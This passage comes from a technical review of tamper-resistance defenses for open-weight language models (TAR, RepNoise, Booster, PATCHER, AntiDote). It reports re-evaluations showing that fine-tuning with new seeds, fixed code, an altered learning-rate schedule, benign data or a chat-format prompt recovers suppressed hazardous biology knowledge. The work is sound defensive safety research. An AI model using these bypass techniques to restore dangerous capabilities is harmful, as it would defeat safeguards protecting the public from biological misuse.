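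The tests stayed within those threat models. Qi and colleagues used only fine-tuning, on the weights that the developers had released. For TAR, they tested the biology model, the only one of the three subject models then available. Their attacks ran for 1,000 steps, fewer than the 5,000 that the developers claimed TAR could resist. They left out TAR's refusal model because its reported benefit was small.

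### The same attacks with different random seeds

A fine-tuning run is partly random, mainly in the order of the training examples. Software generates that order from a number called a seed, so changing the seed changes the order. Qi and colleagues ran three attacks from the TAR developers' own list, using the developers' code and five seeds for each attack.

The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. In the repeated runs, results for each attack varied widely, and the published figures all fell within the range, so the developers had not misreported them. But the most successful of the five runs for each attack brought accuracy above 60%, compared with about 70% for the model before any defense.

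Results vary widely between runs of the same attack, so a defender who reports only one run can miss successes that an attacker would find by trying repeatedly and keeping the best result. If an attack works one time in five, a single test will probably record a successful defense, but an attacker who tries five seeds has about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can check each run by asking the model a few questions on the forbidden subject, and stop when one works.

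RepNoise failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code kept the examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next word, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with that code. When they shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs at two of the three learning rates produced a model about as harmful as an attacked model with no defense.

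### Other code and a slightly different attack

Qi and colleagues next rewrote the attacks using a standard training program from Hugging Face, whose software many people use for fine-tuning. The attacks on TAR became more stable and generally more successful. The model defended with RepNoise was now as vulnerable as the undefended one.

A bug in the original attack code may partly explain why RepNoise did well in its original tests. The code trained the model to predict the attacker's questions and the blank tokens that pad short texts to a common length, as well as the harmful answers, which weakened the attack. People who build a defense have little reason to look for such bugs, because a weak attack makes their defense look strong. The tests were also flawed because 75.3% of their questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. The defense still failed with separate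 sets of questions for each purpose.

The most telling change Qi and colleagues made to the TAR attacks was a small adjustment to the learning-rate schedule. They had plotted the attacker's loss during two of the original attacks and seen it jump in the first few steps, where the gradients were very large. They suspected that the resulting oversized updates were damaging the model and stopping the attack, so they changed the schedule to keep the early updates small and left everything else the same. The jump largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack recovered most of the forbidden knowledge every time, using no more computation than the version that sometimes failed.

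This is adaptive evaluation as researchers had come to practise it on image classifiers. If the explanation is right, the loss plateau depends partly on the attacker's training being unstable at the start, so ordinary techniques for stabilising training would weaken it. The developers hadn't included the schedule in their test attacks, although people often use it when fine-tuning models for harmless reasons.

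Using the same schedule, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on harmless biology text from the retain set, and its accuracy on the forbidden questions largely came back. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. They argue that if training had removed the information from a model, fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain it couldn't bring it back.

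This result and the TAR developers' own can both be correct. Their harmless-text attacks left biology accuracy at 24%, but the attacks in the final TAR paper ran for half as many steps and without the new schedule.

In some runs, the attacks on the biology model also restored its accuracy in chemistry and cybersecurity. Nobody had tried to remove those subjects from this model, so the defense had apparently suppressed them as a side effect.

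### Asking the question differently

One weakness showed up without any fine-tuning. The usual way to score WMDP is to show the model a four-option question and check which of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability as the next token. Scored this way, the first biology model that the TAR developers released got about 25%, the same as guessing.

Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama 3's ordinary chat format. The model now tended to reply in sentences instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify its answers. It scored above 45% by either method. Putting only the marker that normally opens a Llama text in front of the plain question raised accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8% under the usual scoring.

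So the first TAR model had kept a good deal of the knowledge and would give it to anyone who asked in the format most users use. TAR's threat model doesn't cover jailbreaks, but prompting the model this way is hardly a jailbreak.

The developers released a second biology model in October 2024, after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. It scored between 24.3% and 28.1% with and without the chat format and the opening marker, and having people or GPT-4o read its answers made no difference. At the developers' request, the tests with different seeds, code and schedules described above all used this model, so the first model's flaws can't explain the attacks that succeeded in those tests.

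### What the defense did to the rest of the model

The TAR developers measured the general ability of their biology models with MMLU, which is also multiple choice. A model can do fairly well on it by ranking four letters correctly, even if it can no longer write a paragraph. Qi and colleagues added tests that require written answers.

| Test | No defense | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
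| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests fulfilled) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
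| HEx-PHI (harmful requests fulfilled) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The TAR developers had themselves reported a drop of about ten points on MMLU, but the other damage was worse. The second model solved about one in twenty school mathematics problems, while the original solved three in four. Many of the second model's answers began sensibly and then turned into unrelated words and fragments of code.

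These figures also overstate how well the TAR models would work in practice. The models were so sensitive to the opening marker that Qi and colleagues ran every test with and without it and kept the better score, but a user would have to choose one format for everything. With the marker, the second model solved none of the programming problems and 0.2% of the reasoning tasks. Without it, the MT-Bench score fell from 5.3 to 2.3.

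The last two rows show that training the model to resist attacks on its biology knowledge made it more willing to help with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues think the training partly erased the refusals Llama had learned earlier, as ordinary fine-tuning often does.

They also wrote 100 elementary biology questions with GPT-4o's help, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the replies by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. The undefended model's replies averaged 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0 and the second's 16.4. The second model often answered with nonsense. It was safer than the first when asked about dangerous biology in a different format, but worse at answering biology questions of any kind.

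### Two faults and their repair

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the first model's trouble with prompts to its training data. Part of the retain set was a large public collection of instructions and answers that contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so the retain loss had trained the model to keep some of the knowledge that the tamper-resistance loss was meant to suppress. They cleaned the collection and retrained the models with the same method and settings, which produced the second biology model.

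The contamination could also explain why the first model was better at elementary biology. A retain set containing plenty of biology would preserve the model's ability to write fluently about the subject, including its dangerous topics. Neither group tested this explanation, but it fits the perplexity scores. It also suggests that how the text is divided between the two sets matters as much as the training method.

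The second fault was in how the software loaded the data. TAR's code was set to use a random order of examples, but the library it used for training on several GPUs replaced the user's seed with a default one. Qi and colleagues had noticed the problem and avoided it by shuffling the data beforehand. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that it had affected both their defense and their tests, so that the orders used in the test attacks were a subset of those used in the simulated attacks during training. The tests were therefore much weaker evidence that the model could resist an attacker who shuffled the data.

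After fixing this, they repeated one 1,000-step attack on a biology model with five different orders. In all five runs, the attacker's loss stayed on its plateau for the first 500 steps, and then the runs diverged, as the re-evaluation had found. They report that the plateau was also consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their other attacks, and they reran all the tests at that length, averaging three seeds for each attack.

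### How the claim changed

The September 2024 preprint of the TAR paper and the final 2025 version describe the same method but make different claims about it. The accuracies below are for biology.

| | Preprint, September 2024 | Final paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Example of a reasonable attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
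| Test attacks in biology | 28 | 26 |
| Length of test attacks | 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
| TAR, accuracy after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| RMU, accuracy after attack | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| LLMU, accuracy after attack | 58.2% | 61.3% |

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded in the preprint that tamper resistance "is a tractable problem", but in the final abstract they say only that progress on it is possible.

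The last two rows suggest that the test did not get easier when the attacks were cut to 500 steps. RMU and LLMU did worse in the shorter tests than in the longer ones, presumably because the corrected tests and the revised list of attacks were harder in other respects. TAR's average also got worse, but by less than RMU's, so its lead over RMU grew from 26 points to 30.

Some of the preprint's smaller findings changed too. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that leaving out Random Mapping, the initial safeguard, raised accuracy after attacks from 31.3% to 46.9%, and they called that step important for strong tamper resistance. In the final version, Random Mapping no longer lowers accuracy after attacks. The average benefit of adding the mixed-text attack to the simulated set shrank from 19 points to 10.

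The preprint has one useful comparison that the final paper leaves out. When the retain loss did not match the model's activations to those of a reference model, MMLU was 49.6% instead of 54.9%, and accuracy after attacks was 38.7% instead of 31.3%. These numbers come from the first round of models and tests, so they are only a rough guide to how much the matching helps.

### Naming the attacks that a defense covers

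Qi and colleagues say they aimed to show how hard evaluation is, using TAR and RepNoise as case studies. They argue that a developer who claims a safeguard is durable in general has to test it against every way an attacker might modify the weights, which is close to impossible. A developer who makes a narrower claim should state which attacks it covers and search that smaller set thoroughly. Their model for this is the TL-15 rating for safes, which specifies both the time (15 minutes) and the tools.

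By this standard, the final TAR paper is better than the preprint but still not right. "Hundreds of steps" specifies the attacker's time but not the tools. According to the abstract, adversaries cannot remove the safeguards within that budget, yet adapter attacks largely removed them in the paper's own biology tests. A TL-15-style rating would have put that exception next to the number of steps.

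Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results over a list of attacks. In the preprint, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations of one attack on one dataset, and only two used adapters, so the most effective attack had little influence on the average. They suggest accounting for clusters of similar attacks and giving more weight to the worst case.

The first suggestion matters less than the second. The 26 attacks in the final TAR paper fall into 11 classes, and counting each class equally gives an average of about 36%, close to the published 35.2%. Neither average shows the worst case, which was 68%. The worst case also has to be taken across random seeds, because a developer can't control which seed an attacker uses. The paper averages results over three seeds, so an attack listed at 53% could have failed with one seed and nearly succeeded with the other two.

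### What survived

The re-evaluation refuted the claim in the preprint. Three attacks from Tamirisa and colleagues' own list, run with their own code, defeated the safeguard within 1,000 steps, and they accept that result. The re-evaluation also showed that the first model had not lost its biology knowledge, and that both models had lost far more general ability than MMLU suggests. RepNoise kept very little of its protection against attacks within the range its developers had said it could withstand.

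Qi and colleagues didn't directly test the claim about 500 steps, because they ran all their attacks on TAR for 1,000. The 18 biology attacks that TAR resisted in the final paper each averaged 30% or less over three seeds. If two of the three runs ended at 25%, the third can't have gone much above 40%, so none of those attacks came close to full recovery with any seed. Qi and colleagues didn't compare TAR with other unlearning methods, and they acknowledge that it still made some attacks harder and could raise an attacker's costs.

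They also didn't test the chemistry, cybersecurity or refusal models. The weaknesses they found come from the training method and the software, so there is no obvious reason to expect these models to do better with longer attacks, but nobody has shown that the models do worse.

The largest gap in the final paper's 26 attacks is the altered learning-rate schedule, which was the most reliable of the full fine-tuning attacks. The closest attack among the 26 is the schedule that repeatedly restarts, which TAR resisted only in part. Running the altered schedule for 500 steps on the second biology model would take one ordinary fine-tuning run per seed, and would test the narrowed claim much better than another dozen variations on attacks that TAR already resists.

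## 2025–2026: The cost of simulating attacks and cheaper ways to do it

A 500-step attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is one ordinary fine-tuning run. To build a model that could withstand such attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated 48,000 attack steps, 96 times as many. They list the computation needed for larger models as a limitation of their method, TAR. Later defenses aim for similar protection with less computation. Two shorten the simulated attack to a single step, another reuses the result of a long attack for a thousand updates, and a fourth trains a second network to produce harmful weight changes directly.

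### What one TAR run computes

Nearly all of TAR's computation goes to gradients. Each round requires 64 gradients for the simulated attack, 16 for the tamper-resistance loss (one at every fourth attack step) and one for the retain loss. Over 750 rounds that comes to 60,750 gradients, of which 48,000 are for the attacks and 12,000 for the tamper-resistance loss. Measuring the tamper-resistance loss after every step instead of every fourth would have added 36,000.

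By a rough estimate, the whole run takes 130 GPU-hours, or 16 hours on the eight A100 GPUs that Tamirisa and colleagues used. Each attack step used 64 texts, and much of the biology data came in pieces of up to 256 tokens. If every batch had that size, the run processed about a billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what pre-training uses. By a common rule of thumb, a gradient takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which comes to about $4.7\times 10^{19}$ operations for eight billion weights over the whole run. Each GPU can sustain perhaps $10^{14}$ operations a second, about a third of its peak speed.

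A university laboratory could easily do a single run, but testing takes nearly as much compute as training. The 26 biology attacks, at 500 steps and three seeds each, add up to 39,000 steps. Training and properly testing ten versions of the defense would take ten times as much compute as one. The refusal model took much less compute to train, with only 100 rounds and 6,400 attack steps.

### What an exact gradient would take

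Computing the exact gradient requires storing the weights at every step of the attack. At 16 GB a copy, TAR's 64 steps take about 1 TB. The eight GPUs have 640 GB in total, which must also hold the activations from each forward pass.

With checkpointing, the defender could save the weights at every eighth step. To work backwards through the attack, it would restart from the last saved copy, rerun eight steps, use the resulting weights, discard them, and move to the previous saved copy. At most about 15 copies would exist at once, taking 240 GB. But the simulated attacker uses AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, and restarting requires these too. Each saved state is then three times as large, and 15 of them take 720 GB, again more than the GPUs have. The defender could move some copies to the computer's main memory, but copying them back would take time.

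Checkpointing also takes more computing time. Each round would need 64 gradients for the attack, nearly 64 more to rerun it, and one Hessian-vector product per step, which takes about as much computing as two gradients. The total is equivalent to roughly 256 gradients instead of 64. The tamper-resistance loss would still need 16 gradients, because a single backward sweep can include them all. The exact version would therefore need three to four times as much computing as TAR, or two to three days by the estimate above.

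That takes a lot of compute but is possible for one model of this size, although differentiating twice through a model split across eight GPUs is harder to program than you would expect from the operation count. The memory problem largely disappears with a model a few times smaller.

### How TAR fits on eight GPUs

Even without the exact gradient, a TAR round has to hold six 16 GB blocks in memory at once: the original weights, the attacked copy, the attacker's gradient, the two running averages for the attacker's optimizer, and the running total of tamper-resistance gradients. That comes to 96 GB before any activations. A software library splits each block into eight slices, one per GPU.

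The defender's optimizer also keeps running averages, which take up about another 32 GB. The attack doesn't use them, so Tamirisa and colleagues move them to CPU memory before each attack. The attacker's optimizer has to start from scratch in every round, as a real attacker's would.

With a running total of the gradients, the GPUs don't have to store the results of every pause. Keeping the total adds no communication between them, since each GPU can add up and apply its own slice. The preference loss for the refusal model needs the original model's probabilities. Tamirisa and colleagues also computed these for the whole dataset in advance, so they didn't have to keep a second eight-billion-weight model loaded.

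None of this reduces the number of steps in an attack. A round still takes 64, which must run in order, so extra GPUs can speed up each step but can't run the steps in parallel. Reusing one attack run as many shorter attacks had already removed the most obvious waste.

### Booster: an attack of one step

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cuts the simulated attack to a single step. It defends against a different attacker, a customer of a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, some of which may be harmful, and the provider fine-tunes its own model on them and runs the result on its own servers. The customer never holds the weights and controls only the data, so the provider chooses the optimizer, the step size and the number of steps.

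Booster changes the safety training that the provider does beforehand. It uses refusals to harmful requests, with loss $L_{\text{safe}}$, and harmful answers to such requests, with loss $L_{\text{harm}}$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\Big(L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')\Big), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert}$$

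Here $\theta'$ is the model after one harmful step of fixed length $\alpha$, and the bracket is how much that step lowers the harmful loss. Huang and colleagues want the drop to be small, so that harmful examples in a customer's data teach the model slowly. They treat the step as a constant when differentiating, and the update direction becomes

$$\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')\big)$$

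This takes three gradients per update, and no copies of the model along a long attack.

The first-order shortcut loses less accuracy in Booster than in TAR. For a short step, the drop in the harmful loss is approximately $\alpha$ times the length of the harmful gradient. The derivative of this drop is then approximately $\alpha$ times the Hessian times a unit vector, and the difference between the two harmful gradients in the update estimates it well. Booster therefore keeps the leading curvature term, and the terms it drops are smaller by a further factor of $\alpha$.

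Booster therefore minimizes the steepness of the harmful loss at the released weights. The loss can be flat where it is high and an attacker makes little progress, but it is also flat at its minimum, where the model is already harmful. In the one-weight bowl with its lowest point at the harmful solution, a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.995 from ten units away and by only 0.095 from one unit away. The penalty alone would move the weights towards the harmful solution, and only the refusal loss counteracts this. The measurements of Huang and colleagues are consistent with this. Their model started with a lower harmful loss than an ordinary safety-trained model, but the loss fell more slowly during fine-tuning and ended higher after 2,000 steps.

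Booster worked well in the service setting. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews to classify as positive or negative and the rest harmful. They counted how often a classifier judged the model's answers to new harmful instructions unsafe.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
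| 5% | 21.9% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 25.5% |

With 10% harmful data, accuracy on the film reviews was 93.2% with Booster and 93.1% without it. At that level, Booster also lowered the share of unsafe answers from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B.

The protection weakened as the customer sent more data. When the customer sent 2,500 examples instead of 1,000, with 10% still harmful, unsafe answers rose to 50.9%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary training. Making the simulated step five times longer than the default also raised unsafe answers, from 8.3% to 72.4%, far worse than having no defense. Fifty harmful examples were enough to simulate the attack, but 20 were not.

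Safety training with Booster took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, about as expected from three gradients per update, and used 57.9 GB of GPU memory instead of 49.3. RepNoise took 2.69 hours and used 72.5 GB. Huang and colleagues stress that a provider does this training only once, however many customers fine-tune the model afterwards. A defense that acts during fine-tuning adds time to every job. If it lengthened each six-minute job by half, it would have added more time than Booster's extra 1.32 hours after 27 customers.

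### Antibody: one step before, and control afterwards

*Antibody* (2026) also simulates an attack, but only one step of it. According to Zloczower and colleagues, its safety training uses a penalty like Booster's, trains the model that results from the harmful step to give a generic refusal, and includes a term that favors weights around which the loss is flat. In a second stage, during the customer's fine-tuning, the provider gives some training examples more weight than others.

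Antibody therefore assumes even more provider control than Booster does, since the provider has to run the fine-tuning using Antibody's procedure. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the second stage, so only the first is useful to an open-weight developer.

*Antibody* lists the heavy computation in its second stage as a primary concern, because the provider must repeat it for every request. It also acknowledges that the defense isn't robust to fine-tuning with a large learning rate. A provider can manage this weakness by capping the learning rate at a safe value. For open weights, the weakness would be close to disqualifying, because the attacker can choose any learning rate and keep trying others.

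### PATCHER: one long attack, a thousand updates

PATCHER is meant for attackers who hold the weights and can update all of them. Each of its 15 loops runs one 300-step attack, records the resulting change in the weights, $\delta$ (the attack vector), and then uses the same $\delta$ for 1,000 updates on the original weights, which lower

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

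Here $\alpha$ is a mixing weight set to one half, not Booster's step length. The first term trains the model to refuse after someone has added the attack vector to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse as released. Using only the first term gave the lowest compliance with harmful requests, but it made training unstable and could leave the model writing incoherent answers.

Fifteen attacks of 300 steps each take 4,500 attack steps, and 15,000 updates with two gradients each take 30,000 gradient computations. Running a new attack for every update, as TAR does, would have taken 4.5 million attack steps.

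The price is that $\delta$ goes stale. As the defender moves the weights, a new attack would follow a different path, and the old vector becomes a worse imitation of it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* bounds the effect. If the simulated and the real attack have the same length $k$ and the defender has used the vector for $r$ updates, the relative error in its gradient is at most

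$$B + \eta^2 M_{\text{att}} M_{\text{def}}\,k\,r + O(\eta^3)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the two $M$s limit how sharply the losses curve, and $B$ is the error from the first-order approximation, which doesn't depend on $r$. The developers' argument is that reuse enters only through the square of a small learning rate.

With real run lengths, that square isn't always small enough. With the same invented value as before, $\eta M = 0.001$ for both losses, and a 300-step attack, $B$ is about 0.35. Reusing the vector adds 0.06 after 200 updates and 0.3 after 1,000, when the $O(\eta^3)$ terms are no longer negligible either. The experimental results are consistent with this. After the standard fine-tuning attack, the model complied with 8.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests when the defender replaced the vector every 200 updates, 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000. If the total number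 of updates stayed at 15,000, replacing the vector every 200 would take 75 attacks and about 50% more gradients than the default, which seems worthwhile for halving the attacker's success.

The developers also made a parallel version. One process attacks its most recent copy of the model while another continues defending and uses each new attack when it is ready. The attack is therefore always a little out of date. This made no real difference on AdvBench, but compliance with requests from BeaverTails rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

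The table lists their cost measurements and the models' compliance with AdvBench prompts after an attack that used BeaverTails data. Vaccine, a defense from the group that developed Booster, trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations.

| Defense | Training time | GPU memory | Compliance after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 hours | 35 GB | 56.0% |
| Vaccine | 1.33 hours | 36 GB | 72.6% |
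| Booster | 3.32 hours | 54 GB | 57.4% |
| TAR | 2.50 hours | 71 GB | 91.2% |
| PATCHER, one process | 2.25 hours | 44 GB | 18.2% |
| PATCHER, parallel | 1.55 hours | 91 GB | 19.0% |

Booster again took about three times as long as ordinary safety training, but it gave no added protection against this attack. The attack updated all of the model's weights for 2,000 steps, whereas Booster's own tests had used adapters. A one-step simulation may be adequate when a provider limits later fine-tuning, but these results give no evidence that it helps against someone who can train freely.

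TAR's result is harder to believe. In the experiments of Tamirisa and colleagues, the refusal version ended 8.6 points below ordinary refusal training after an attack, but in the PATCHER comparison it ended 35 points above. Tamirisa and colleagues began with a model that Meta had already trained to refuse, while the PATCHER comparison began with models that had no safety training, and a rival group ran TAR. So the 91.2% is weak evidence that TAR fails on refusals in general, and the 2.5 hours is equally weak evidence of how long a good TAR run takes.

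### AntiDote: a network that writes the attack

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, September 2025) simulates attacks without a fine-tuning run. Instead, it trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to generate harmful adapters. Its threat model is an attacker who has full access to an open-weight model's weights and no fixed budget or method.

The hypernetwork takes as input the activations that a harmful prompt produces in one layer of the defended model. From these activations it computes two thin matrices, $U$ and $V$, whose product is a change to that layer's weights. Adding the changes to the model gives an attacked model in one pass, without any training steps.

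The two networks then take turns. In the attacker's turn, the defended model stays frozen and the hypernetwork learns to write adapters that make the harmful answer more likely than the refusal. In the defender's turn, the hypernetwork stays frozen and the defender minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log p_{\text{adv}}(y_r\mid x) - \log p_{\text{adv}}(y_h\mid x)\big)$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the probability under the attacked model, $y_r$ the refusal and $y_h$ the harmful answer. This is TAR's preference loss without the comparison to the original model, so nobody has to keep a copy of that model in memory for it. The defender also removes the adapter and trains the clean model on ordinary tasks, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. Sanyal and colleagues keep this step separate so that the harmful adapter doesn't distort the gradient that protects the model's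 general ability.

AntiDote saves more memory by training only an adapter for the defender and moving whatever isn't in use to the CPU. It reports that generating an attack with its hypernetwork is orders of magnitude faster than one step of fine-tuning, and that the compute required is constant whatever the size of the model. That can be true only of the hypernetwork's own computation. The hypernetwork needs the defended model's activations, which take a forward pass through that model, and updating either the attacker or the defender sends gradients back through the whole attacked model. The compute for a training step therefore still grows with model size, but no longer with attack length.

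Sanyal and colleagues also present the hypernetwork as a way to avoid the first-order approximation, because the defender can differentiate through the hypernetwork exactly. This is true, but the defense never simulates an attacker who trains an adapter in the ordinary way, so the exact gradient is for an attack that no one will carry out. The hypernetwork is harder to defend against than a real attacker in one respect, because it writes a new adapter for each prompt, whereas a real attacker ends up with one for all prompts.

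Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models against 52 attacks and report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier tamper-resistance and unlearning methods, while general ability fell by less than 0.5%. The attacks include jailbreak prompts and manipulation of activations as well as changes to the weights, so an overall score doesn't measure resistance to fine-tuning alone. Neither the PATCHER experiments nor those of Zloczower and colleagues included attacks on an AntiDote model.

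### How the cost grows

The number of gradients TAR computes is about 1.25 times the number of rounds times the length of the simulated attack, and the computation per gradient is proportional to the number of weights. The table extends the earlier estimate of 130 GPU-hours to longer attacks and larger models, keeping 750 rounds and the same batches.

| Simulated attack | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
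|---|---|---|---|
| 64 steps | 130 GPU-hours | 1,100 | 16,000 |
| 500 steps | 1,000 GPU-hours | 9,000 | 130,000 |
| 5,000 steps | 10,000 GPU-hours | 90,000 | 1.3 million |

These estimates are optimistic because larger models spend more time passing data between GPUs, and nobody knows whether 750 rounds would still be enough. They are pessimistic for models that use only some of their weights on each token, as many of the largest do.

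Even the bottom row comes to only about 77 billion tokens, less than 1% of a ten-trillion-token pre-training run. This share doesn't depend on model size, because a larger model raises both costs in the same proportion. A company that can afford to pre-train a model can therefore afford one TAR run on it, but the tuning and testing around that run could multiply the cost many times over, as could having to simulate several kinds of attack.

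The methods that use less compute separate these factors. If PATCHER's 15 attacks ran for 5,000 steps each, they would take 75,000 gradients, and its updates would take another 30,000. The total would be three times today's, with attacks 17 times as long. Booster takes three gradients per update and simulates one step, and AntiDote's compute doesn't depend on a number of attack steps. But PATCHER's gains had already slowed beyond 300 simulated steps, so simulating 5,000 might not help.

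Memory is a firmer limit than compute. TAR's six blocks of weights, gradients and running averages take 96 GB for a model with eight billion weights, 840 GB for 70 billion and 12 TB for a trillion. Even without activations, the 70-billion case does not fit on eight 80 GB GPUs, and the trillion case would fill 150 of them. Training only an adapter avoids most of this, since the frozen weights need no gradients or running averages. The frozen weights of a 27-billion-weight model take 54 GB.

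The largest model on which any of these defenses has been trained has 27 billion weights. It is one of ten models that Sanyal and colleagues used, the smallest of which has 0.6 billion, and in each the defender trained only an adapter. Booster's largest was Gemma2-9B, also with adapters. The defenses that simulate a fine-tuning run of many steps, TAR and PATCHER, have been trained only on models with up to eight billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 15 times that many.

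## Whether a defended model has lost the capability or only resists the optimizer

Training against simulated attacks produces a model on which a certain range of real attacks fail. They may fail because the model no longer contains the forbidden knowledge, so the attacker would have to teach it again, or because the knowledge is still in the weights but the attacker's training breaks down or stalls before recovering it. The first is removal and the second is obstruction. Post-attack accuracy can be near 25% in both cases, but only removal gives a developer much reason to expect that an untried attack will also fail.

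### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If the knowledge is gone | If it is only hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Other optimizers and step sizes | All of them need plenty of text on the subject | Some succeed quickly and others fail completely |
| Other prompts | No way of asking gets the answers | A different format may get them |
| Other data | Only text that contains the knowledge brings it back | Harmless text may bring it back |
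| General ability after a failed attack | Intact, because the training worked normally | Possibly ruined, because the training broke down |

The last row is informative only when general ability collapses. An attack that stalls on a plateau where the weights hardly move would leave general ability intact, so intact general ability doesn't rule out obstruction.

Removal can also explain only some of the resistance. A model that has completely forgotten a subject should be about as easy to teach as one that never studied it, so any resistance beyond that must come from obstruction. In Glarou and Jaggi's pre-training experiments, the suppressed model took about 20 times as much medical text to teach as a model that had never seen the subject, so lack of knowledge explains about a twentieth of its resistance. Similarly, *SOPHON*'s protected network learned the restricted task far more slowly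 under momentum than a network with random weights did. MLAC held the attacker at roughly the level of a random network, which is the result expected from removal, although obstruction could produce it too.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the comparison would need a copy that Meta had pre-trained without any biology, so the evidence on TAR is less direct.

Most defenses aren't designed to remove the harmful capability. Zloczower and colleagues divide fifteen defenses into two strategies. Anchoring defenses, which include TAR, are meant to stop the attacker from making progress on harmful data. Self-destruction defenses allow that progress but are meant to make the model's general ability collapse as a result. Only one of the four types of training objective they identify is designed to remove harmful information from the model's activations. RepNoise and one stage of KT-IPA use it.

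### How training can fail when the model has forgotten nothing

The one-weight bowl from the discussion of meta-gradients is enough to show obstruction. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to the harmful solution by $1-\eta a$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $a$ is the curvature of the bowl. If $\eta a = 0.5$, the distance halves at every step and falls to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten steps. If $\eta a = 2.5$, the multiplier is $-1.5$, so each step jumps over the solution and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. After ten steps, the weight is about 58 times as far away as when it started, and the loss is over 3,000 times as high.

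Both attacks face the same model, with the same starting weight and the same solution. One fails because its steps are too long for a bowl this steep. Gradient descent on this loss converges for any step size below $2/a$, so a defender who makes the bowl steeper blocks long steps but not short ones. The attacker who failed can divide the step size by five and reproduce the successful run. Finding out that the step size is too large takes little compute, because the loss explodes within a few steps.

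TAR's simulated attacks use AdamW, which rescales its steps and would not diverge like this. But if its steps are longer than the valley is wide, it can keep jumping from one wall to the other.

With a single weight, raising the curvature $a$ doesn't slow the attacker, who can shrink the step size $\eta$ to keep $\eta a$ at 0.5. To slow the attacker, the defender needs the loss to have high curvature in some directions and low curvature in others. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 1,000 and another, which the harmful ability also depends on, has a curvature of 1. The step size has to stay below 0.002 or the first weight diverges. At 0.001, the second weight closes only 0.1% of its remaining distance per step and needs about 2,300 steps for a tenfold reduction. Without the high-curvature direction, a step size of 0.5 would achieve that reduction in four steps. Adam recovers most of the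 lost speed in this example because it adjusts each weight's step separately. It recovers less in a real network, where the high-curvature directions are mixtures of many weights.

Some defenses are designed to slow an attacker's convergence. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) includes a construction that raises the curvature of the loss while changing the model's function by at most a small amount. For example, consider a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, whose output is $uv$. The harmful output is 1, and the model starts at $u = v = 0.5$, so its output is 0.25. Multiplying $u$ by 100 and dividing $v$ by 100 leaves the output at 0.25, so nobody who only used the model would notice. But a gradient step of size 0.05 moves the original model's output to 0.27 and the rescaled model's output to 94.

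Rescaling does not make the model safer in any lasting way. One step with a step size of 0.0004 takes it from 0.25 to 1.00. The attacker could also undo the rescaling with one multiplication and one division, without any training data.

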